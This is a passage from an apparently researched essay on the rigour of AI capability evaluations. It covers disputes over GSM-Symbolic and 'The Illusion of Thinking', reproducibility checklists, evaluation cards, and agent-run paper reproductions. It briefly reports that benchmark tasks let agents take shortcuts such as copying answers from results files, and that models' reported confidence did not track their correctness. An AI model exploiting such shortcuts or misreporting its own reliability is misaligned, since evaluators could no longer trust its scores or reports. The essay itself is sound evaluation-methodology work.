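Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data. Their claim covered language models in general, but 21 of the 25 models they tested had 27 billion parameters or fewer. The strongest model tested, o1-preview, did about as well when the problems had two extra conditions as when they didn't.

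The drop on new names and numbers is the weakest part of the evidence. Gemma2-9b-it fell by 7.9 points from its score of 87% on the 100 original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested such drops by treating the original score as exact, which makes this one about 19 standard errors. But the original score has a standard error of 3.4 points, and allowing for that reduces the drop to about 2.3 standard errors. The other models' drops are not independent confirmation, since every model took the same 100 original questions. The results table also seems to contain copying errors, since five base models have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new questions as their fine-tuned versions.

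The new questions were also slightly harder. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* notes that one published template replaces the number 14 with a number between 85 and 200. On that template, addition errors from the larger numbers alone would be expected to lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points and Llama 3 8B's by less than one point. Phi-3.5-mini's actual drop on the whole test was 5.9 points.

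Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper, accepting that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions but rejecting those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a school problem should solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so any variation is a sign that the model does not understand it. The argument has some merit, because scores changed even when only the names did and the arithmetic stayed the same. But it requires perfect consistency, even though a model that solves only nine out of ten versions of a problem may be unreliable without being unable to reason.

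Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models using a statistical method that accounts for the difficulty of each template. Eight showed a significant change. Chance alone would produce about one, so the effect is probably real for some models. In four of the eight, the change was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the larger numbers. With phi-2, it disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. For two others, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training, as the Apple group had proposed.

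The other 12 models may also have changed by a few points, which is easy to miss with 100 templates. But the result rules out the broadest version of the claim, that every model fails in the same way for the same reason.

None of this explains why GPT-4o's score fell by more than 30 points when irrelevant remarks were added to the questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 1,000 of the template questions, of which 945 were usable. Scores fell about as far as in the original paper.

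GPT-5.5 then checked whether each of the 945 remarks really was irrelevant, and passed only 117. One that passed was that Luis took three days of unpaid leave in February, in a question about a later month. One that failed was that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which a sensible reader would take into account. On the 117 remaining questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

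The sample is small. If a remark changed the outcome on 5% of the questions, the standard error of the drop would be about 2 points, so the rerun could have missed a real drop of 3 or 4 points, but not one of 30.

The filtering is a bigger worry because a language model chose which questions to keep. It may have kept the ones that language models answer easily, which would be the opposite of adversarial collection. A second model used as a checker passed 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, so the two often disagreed about what counts as irrelevant. However, the drops were indistinguishable from zero under either checker. People would have to check the remarks to settle this.

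The data in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* suggest that the effect shrank because ambiguous questions were filtered out, not because models improved. GPT-4o, a 2024 model tested in the version that was current when the original paper came out, also did well on the filtered questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* nevertheless concludes that the original findings were valid for the models of 2024 but no longer describe the best ones.

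Some of the original failures were still real mistakes. In one published example, Liam buys school supplies, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90, which is hard to defend as a reasonable reading of the question. Because Apple's full set of questions is not public, nobody outside Apple can say how many failures were like this one rather than like the basketball question.

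### Towers, boats and "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, several of the same researchers made a similar claim about reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves.
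- **Checker Jumping:** swap N red and N blue checkers along a line, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** ferry N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to list every move. A program checked the list, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens. Non-reasoning models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles but fell behind on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

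Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Newspapers covered their paper widely, and many commentators treated it as proof that the models could not reason at all.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) raised two main objections, one of which was that the answers were too long to fit within the models' token limit. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). This objection is correct for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the results for more than 12 disks. But the models started to fail at seven or eight disks, and eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is well under the limit.

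Lawsen's first draft overestimated the tokens needed. After correcting this, he argued instead that the models chose to stop early, and quoted one model's output about avoiding making the answer too long. That may explain some of the shorter answers, but not why the first illegal move with eight disks typically came after only about 40 moves.

A low but steady rate of slips explains the collapse better. Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect list is then that probability multiplied by itself once for every move:

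| Disks | Moves | Perfect list if 99% of moves are right | Perfect list if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move if errors are independent. A model that follows the right procedure throughout but makes occasional errors could therefore show a sharp collapse in its final score. Real errors are not independent, however, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10, which independent errors would not produce on average. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the collapse remained when they set R1's temperature to zero, so random sampling was not the main cause of the errors.

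Lawsen also objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The boat held three people for larger groups, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs. The grader counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure, even if the answer correctly called them impossible. Shojaee and colleagues also removed these cases, but explained that six or more pairs need a larger boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle. They fairly pointed out that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 moves. This is better evidence of a weakness than the Hanoi results, because errors have little chance to accumulate over 11 moves.

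Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. Programmers have been writing that program for decades, so a model could recall it from training. His test shows that the models knew the method, but Shojaee and colleagues were testing whether models could carry it out step by step, and found that giving them the method in the prompt did not help.

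Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, in ten trials per size, so output limits do not fully explain the failures. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth without end.

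The results for River Crossing were very different. Using only solvable puzzles, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. This takes almost no planning, because two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, over and over, until everyone is across. But it takes 197 crossings, which shows that the model could write nearly 200 correct moves in a row. Gemini also had little trouble with the small puzzles that use a two-person boat, where the earlier models' accuracy had collapsed at three pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

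Reasoning models in 2025 made mistakes when they carried out long procedures by hand, and they were weak at some tightly constrained puzzles, but the evidence never supported the claim that they faced a general barrier to reasoning. A person who had to write down 1,023 moves without a mistake would probably fail too, and nobody would conclude that the person could not reason.

### From failure to inability

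A model can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. It would always fail the test without the ability, and would still fail 30% of the time with it, because of an awkward prompt, a token limit or a faulty grader. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 0.3/1.3, or about 23%.

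A pass can be much more informative than a failure. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having an ability, and models with the ability pass the test 70% of the time. If models without it pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model has the ability to 93%. But if contamination lets half of the models without the ability pass, a pass raises it only to 58%. Which result is stronger evidence depends on how often the test fails models that have the ability and passes models that don't, and these error rates are seldom published.

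Capable models most often fail because of poor elicitation. GPT-NeoX-20B seemed to know no school science until somebody changed the answer format. A faulty grader can be harder to notice because the low score looks ordinary. Part of Apple's river-crossing test was impossible, but nobody saw this until an outsider who knew the mathematics of such puzzles examined it. The basketball question has an answer key that penalises careful readers.

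Even when a test is fair, a failure is evidence only about the model tested. BERT did fail at commonsense reasoning, but readers could conclude nothing about DeBERTa from that. To claim that language models as a class cannot do something, a researcher needs either an argument that covers the whole class, as Bender and Koller's was meant to, or failures that persist in the strongest models available. A claim based on such failures also needs a date, because stronger models keep being released. Bowman proposed that researchers who report a failure should routinely state such details.

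Evidence that a model can't do a task becomes stronger as researchers rule out other explanations for its failure. Gemini failed at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks even though it had to write only a few moves at a time. This made a limit on output length a poor explanation and strengthened the case for a real weakness.

By these standards, the broadest negative claims have not lasted. The AI-written proofs of 2026 refute the claim that language models can only imitate reasoning steps from their training data, unless "reasoning" is defined so that no result could demonstrate it. Clearly irrelevant remarks in school problems no longer cause many errors, at least for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and they may never have caused as many as the 2024 scores suggested.

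Other weaknesses have lasted longer. The same two Claude models still tend to act on a doubtful detail instead of ignoring it, though whether that is a fault depends on what the person asking meant. Inconsistency remains a clearer problem. In 2026, *SaaS-Bench* showed that one agent's score on the same task varied widely between runs. The published Tower of Hanoi failures come from 2025 models and are no more evidence about late-2026 models than ReasoNet's failures were about BERT.

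## Remedies and the evidence that they work

Most proposed remedies each address one kind of failure. Checklists and templates are meant to stop authors from leaving out settings, and reproduction challenges are meant to get more results rerun. Access agreements are meant to let outsiders test closed models, and rules about wording are meant to keep claims close to the evidence. All of these take time, and researchers have tested few of them in a way that could show whether they work.

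### Checklists

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and the main language processing conferences followed in 2020. Authors marked yes, no or not applicable for each item, such as whether their paper reported the number of parameters in each model or the error bars on its results. Reviewers could see these answers, but authors did not have to include the information itself.

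Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklists from four language processing conferences held in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers accepted submissions with more yes answers at a higher rate. When submissions were grouped by their number of yes answers, that number explained 53% of the variation in acceptance rates. This figure describes group averages, so the answers would predict much less well whether a single paper was accepted.

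The correlation does not show that checklists improve research. Every submission included a checklist, so there was no comparison group without one. A careful team with enough time would probably record its settings and write a better paper even without a form. Reviewers also accepted submissions with all "yes" answers less often than the trend predicts. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors ticked every "yes" box just to get through the form, and they infer that reviewers were judging the papers rather than the checklists.

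Reviewers at two of the conferences also rated how reproducible each paper seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated papers that linked to code 0.30 points higher than papers that didn't, the largest gap for any item. But nobody reran the experiments, so this is evidence only of reviewers' impressions.

The study's best evidence for an effect is a comparison with 2018, before the checklist existed. A team that included Smith and Dodge had checked 50 papers from that year for specific details. Authors in 2020 and 2021 reported eight out of ten of those details more often. However, the earlier figures come from people who checked the papers, and the later ones from authors describing their own. The difference matters because authors said they had shared code for 38.8% of submissions to NeurIPS 2019, but reviewers who checked put the figure at 27.7%. If authors at the language processing conferences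 overstated by the same proportion, the 45.9% who said they linked to code would fall to about 33%.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, rather than self-reports, to check 56,800 papers published at five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The check covered seven kinds of information, including a link to code, the hardware used and the software versions. Among papers with experiments, the share that offered code rose from 13% to 69%. Most of the improvements had started before the conferences introduced checklists.

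The researchers then compared reporting trends for seven kinds of information before and after each of five conferences introduced its checklist. Reporting rose faster afterwards in 15 of the 35 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The exception was hardware, which papers at all five conferences began to describe more often.

This is stronger evidence than the acceptance rates, but it doesn't show that checklists do nothing. A checklist that raised reporting by ten points in its first year and had no further effect would not make the later trend steeper. Some items also had little room to rise, since 91% of papers with experiments used open datasets by 2024. ICML introduced its checklist in 2023, so its later trend rests on two years, and ICLR has only an optional statement. At NeurIPS, which has had a checklist the longest, reporting of five of the seven kinds of information rose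 faster afterwards, though chance alone would produce five or more about 23% of the time. Code sharing would probably have grown without checklists, but they may have had a modest effect on other items.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers whose conclusions others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They multiplied the shares of papers with open code and data and with open data only by success rates of 86% and 33%, respectively, from an earlier study, and did not rerun any experiments. The 86% rate is based on six successes in seven papers and has a 95% Wilson interval of 49% to 97%, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

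A common objection is that authors treat checklists as a formality. Magnusson and colleagues had recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable. EMNLP, a large language processing conference, did this in 2025 for every accepted paper, using a newer checklist that also covers ethics. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined all 3,214 of them. In 15.5% of the checklists from the main track, the authors contradicted themselves, for instance by answering that they had neither used nor created any data or software and then that they had documented it. (The abstract gives 6% for all checklists, which can't be right, since the rate was 18.1% in the only other track.)

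Authors also had to explain certain "no" answers. Of 2,074 such explanations in the main track, 10% were empty and 35% had ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao count both groups as failures, but length is a poor test of an explanation. For example, "The authors did all the rating themselves" is seven words long and fully explains why a paper does not describe rater pay. The empty answers and the contradictions are better evidence of carelessness.

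Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum length for explanations and a form that disables follow-up questions when an author answers no. The form would remove the contradictions from the record, but careless authors could still answer the remaining questions carelessly. Jinnath and Zhao had no unpublished checklists to compare with the published ones, so their results show only that publication did not make every author careful.

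### Templates and shared records

A template gives information a fixed place, whereas a checklist records whether a paper includes it. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short card for each model. The card lists the languages and types of input tested, then the benchmark, scoring metric, prompting method and score for each ability, followed by safety results and any outside risk assessments.

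Dhar and colleagues filled in example cards from developers' own reports. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, has no scoring metric for 6 of its 11 benchmarks and no safety results. Readers can spot these gaps more easily on a card than in a long technical report. However, the example cards have no column for the number of runs or for error bars, so a developer could complete every column and readers still couldn't tell whether a lead exceeds chance. They present the template as preliminary and have not tested whether it improves reporting.

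Templates also work only if developers are willing to fill them in. Reuel and colleagues, whose similarly named Evaluation Cards appeared in June 2026, argue that earlier templates spread poorly because people had to enter the same information repeatedly. Their software instead builds the cards from public records and shows what is missing. For the median benchmark, it could fill only 10.7% of the fields. This approach solves the problem of uptake because developers don't have to do anything, but it cannot recover information that nobody published. The team interviewed twelve people, who mostly liked the cards. This is weak evidence, and the team still plans to study how people use the cards.

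The run records behind those cards come from Every Eval Ever, a shared file format and public repository (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026). Each record lists who ran a test, the model, the settings and the scoring method. Programs automatically convert the output of three popular harnesses to this format. By May 2026, the repository held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

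Those numbers are weak evidence of how many developers have adopted the format, because contributors copied many of the results from leaderboards and papers. The records also lack whatever details their sources left out. In 98% of the results, the company that served the model is unknown or missing, although scores for the same model can vary depending on which company serves it.

Any fixed standard will become outdated. A form designed for multiple-choice questions has no place to record an agent's scaffold or time limit, and whoever writes the next form cannot know what will matter in two years. Batzner and colleagues address this by numbering the versions of their format and adding fields without rewriting old records. But new fields are useful only if people fill them in. Reuel and colleagues have two fields specifically for agent tests, covering the evaluation plan and its limits, and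 both were empty for every agent result in their collection.

### Results for every item

A harness records a model's answer to each item before it computes the total, but developers usually publish only the total. Burnell and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2023 for releasing the individual results as well, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes requiring this. Because every benchmark run already produces the data, the extra cost is mainly in preparing and storing files, whereas Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

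Item-level results allow paired comparisons, which need far fewer items to detect a difference. They also help people find errors. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's public collection of test results, and compared the answers with the official ones item by item. On one benchmark, the two runs had used different items despite following the same procedure, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, but in the rerun Pythia gave answers and got a few right.

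Anyone who saw only the total scores could have taken both for ordinary differences. In the Pythia case, the official score of zero understated what the model could do. This is direct evidence that publishing item-level results exposes mistakes, although three models are a small sample and the records did not always show the cause of a mismatch.

The main objection is that developers may train on whatever evaluators publish. An evaluator can avoid much of this risk by releasing only an identification number for each item and a 1 or 0 for each attempt. One run of GPQA-Diamond produces 198 of these digits, which are enough for a paired test and reveal nothing about the questions. However, an auditor could not use them to detect a grader that rejects correct answers, because that requires reading the answers. For private benchmarks, the evaluator could show the full answers to a few auditors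 under a confidentiality agreement.

### Challenges that reward reruns

Researchers get little credit for confirming another team's results. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has been a venue for such work for years, and in 2026 it became an official track of NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites studies of claims published since 2025. Each study must pass peer review at the journal TMLR before it is presented at the conference, which opens in Sydney on December 6, 2026. The organisers accept confirmations as well as failures to reproduce a claim, so researchers have less reason to look for failures. But each study takes as much work as an ordinary paper, plus months of review, so the challenge can cover only a small share of published claims.

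BlackboxNLP, a workshop on how language models work internally, announced a narrower challenge in 2026. It invited participants to tune a published paper's baselines more thoroughly, remove parts of a method to see which ones mattered, or try the method on other models. This is better suited to finding weak baselines than a plain rerun, which would reproduce a baseline's faults. Researchers found the DeepSpeed bug, for example, only when they retrained the baseline with different software.

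*Position* (2025) proposes that machine learning conferences open a track for refutations and critiques. It argues that a flawed paper wastes the time of everyone who builds on it, especially if the paper has won an award. The track would reward people who find serious mistakes, but if it accepted only refutations, it could also encourage people to present a doubtful failure to reproduce a result as a clear one. The failed reruns of human evaluations showed how easily the team repeating a study can be wrong.

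### Reruns by AI agents

If software could rerun papers cheaply, people could check far more of them. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, asked volunteers to use coding agents to try to reproduce every paper that ICML had accepted that year. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who registered. According to Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people took part over 19 days and examined 2,226 papers, from which they extracted 35,908 claims.

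An automated judge found that the agents had fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. It found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. A low rate of judging errors could account for the last figure, because the average paper had about 16 claims. If every claim were true and the judge wrongly rejected 1.6% of them, about 23% of papers would have at least one rejected claim, assuming that the errors were independent and the agents tested every claim.

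Some of the rejections were correct, including one for a flawed theorem and one for scores distorted by padding tokens, which only fill empty space in a batch. Several authors confirmed the problems and began corrections. But some supposed refutations were wrong, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Abid concludes that agents can help with the growing volume of papers but that people still have to check the agents' findings.

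In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured more carefully how often agents succeed. For each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, they set in advance a target result, a tolerance and a computing budget. For one paper, the target was an accuracy of about 79.42% on a standard set of images. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each agent's logs and checked that the number came from a real experiment. Four agents each tried every paper once.

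| What the paper's authors released | Papers | Reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 14 (41%) | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) | 9 (27%) |
| Data only | 33 | 4 (12%) | 5 (15%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 29 points higher when it had everything than when it had to write the code itself (about 2.9 standard errors). This supports the case for releasing code, although papers without code may also be harder to reproduce for other reasons. Many failures had little to do with what the authors had released. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent implemented the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, and failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average.

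With success rates this low, a failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. Suppose that 90% of published results are right, and that an agent reproduces 45% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, for an overall success rate of 41%. A success raises the chance that a result is right from 90% to 99%, but a failure lowers it only to 84%. A reader who treated every failure as a refutation would therefore be wrong about five times out of six.

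Stronger agents have done far better on an easier task. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench, in which an agent gets a paper's code and data and must get the code running and answer questions about the output. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and several set-ups with OpenAI's models scored 97.4%. The benchmark's creators included only papers whose code they knew would run. RECLAIM has no such filter, and none of the four models tested on it was among the strongest available, so the two studies do not show how much of the gap in scores comes from the papers and how much from the models.

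The scaffold matters here as well. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, where Opus 4.6 scored 100%. Nadgir and colleagues also found that 15 of the benchmark's original 45 tasks had errors, such as wrong answer keys, and that 20 let an agent take a shortcut, for instance by copying a number from a file that already contained the results. These faults were hard to notice until agents became good enough to encounter them.

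Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment, which gives better causal evidence than anything available for checklists or templates. People tried to reproduce 20 papers in machine learning and social science, some with an agent's help and some without. The agent more than halved the time they needed. The true saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without an agent hit the three-hour limit unfinished. The experiment shows that agents can make reruns faster, which addresses the most common reason for not doing them. It provides less evidence on whether people who work with an agent judge the results correctly.

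Evaluators cannot rely on the agents to flag their own doubtful results, either. In repeated CORE-Bench runs, OpenAI's models succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

### Access to closed models

Reruns are of limited use when outsiders cannot run the model or its owner can change it without notice. In the dispute over perplexity, Kaplan suggested letting independent auditors work inside the company. They could check which model version, scaffold and computing budget produced a published score.

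Access like this could have settled the dispute over o3's score on FrontierMath. It would be most useful for agent benchmarks, where the developer was the only source for 15.1% of the results in Reuel and colleagues' collection, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

A company would probably want some control over what the auditors publish. This is sometimes easy to defend, since a report on a model's hacking ability could teach people how to carry out attacks. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. A delay of a few months can also make a report useless to customers, who may have moved on to the next model. Auditors could reduce both problems by marking every redaction and stating how long the company asked them to wait. If the company also chooses its auditors, those who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient.

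### Bowman's rule for reporting failures

Authors can still describe a reproducible, well-documented score badly. Bowman proposed that a paper reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best models available, and whether someone built the test to trick that model or a similar one. This takes a sentence or two and would have prevented most of the underclaiming he describes, such as citing a 2017 experiment as evidence about 2020 systems. He offered it as a rule of thumb for authors and reviewers and did not test whether it changes what readers conclude.

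He intentionally limited the rule to failures. He argued that developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next and try to get rid of failures. An old failure is therefore more likely than an old success to mislead people about current models.

Bowman is right that later models tend to keep earlier models' successes and overcome their failures. BERT scored below chance on a test of commonsense reasoning that DeBERTa nearly solved, and XLNet kept BERT's gains on SQuAD. But successes do not always carry over, as OpenThinker2's losses on three benchmarks and the released o3's lower score on FrontierMath showed. Bowman's argument also assumes that the original success was real, which GPT-4's perfect score on MIT's questions was not.

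The argument also covers only part of the rule. It is a reason to worry more about a model's age when the model fails a test than when it succeeds, but it doesn't apply to test design. An evaluator can choose a test, a prompt or a lucky run that favours a model just as easily as one that tricks it. Successes also depend on the kind of model and the scaffold around it.

Bowman accepted that a matching rule for successes could help, and the cases of overclaiming suggest what it should contain. Authors reporting a success should state which model and set-up succeeded, whether the baseline was the strongest available and equally well tuned, and whether anyone chose the test, prompt or run because the model did well on it.

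### Two claims rewritten

Suppose a developer wants to announce that model X reasons better than model Y. The evidence is a test on GPQA-Diamond in which X averaged 78% and Y averaged 72% over ten runs each. For each question, the developer takes the difference between the two models' success rates. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.30 across the 198 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.30/√198, or 2.1 points. A careful version of the claim, with invented details, might read:

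> On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, model X (version of September 1, 2026) averaged 78.0% and model Y (version of June 3, 2026) averaged 72.0% over ten runs each. Both ran on their developers' own services at the recommended temperature, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer and no tools. The paired difference is 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 10.2). We tried the same five prompts with each model on 50 other questions and kept each model's best prompt. The result applies to English multiple-choice questions of this kind in biology, physics and chemistry. We did not check whether either model had seen the questions in training.

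The word "reasons" is gone because this test does not separate reasoning from recall. The developer would need more evidence to restore it, such as a similar lead on newly written problems that a model could not solve from memory. The sentence about prompts shows that Y had the same chance to do well as X, and the mention of 50 other questions shows that nobody tuned the prompts on the test itself.

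The number of runs also affects whether the claim holds. If each model were run once and 24% of the questions were answered correctly by exactly one of them, the standard error would be 3.5 points. The interval for the same six-point lead would then be −0.8 to 12.8, so the developer could not rule out that the models were equally good.

For a negative claim, take "AI agents cannot reproduce machine learning papers without the authors' code", which someone might conclude from RECLAIM's lowest success rate. The abstract gives that rate without naming the model behind it or mentioning that stronger ones existed. A better version would be:

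In a study published in September 2026, the best of four agents reproduced 5 of 33 chosen results from NeurIPS 2025 papers whose authors had released no code (15%, 95% confidence interval 7 to 31%). The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, all weaker than the leading models of the time. Each made only one attempt per paper, in the same simple scaffold. The researchers did not select papers that these models had failed on.

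The revised wording also omits "cannot", since five successes refute it, and even a score of zero out of 33 would not have justified it. A human baseline would also improve the claim. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier project that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. Those were different papers, but the figure suggests that even a skilled person would fall well short of 100%.

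Developers don't have to put a paragraph like this in a headline, as long as the short version is also true and the details are easy to find. Claims like "X beats Y by six points on a science test" and "Four mid-range AI agents struggled to reproduce papers without code" are as short as most slogans.
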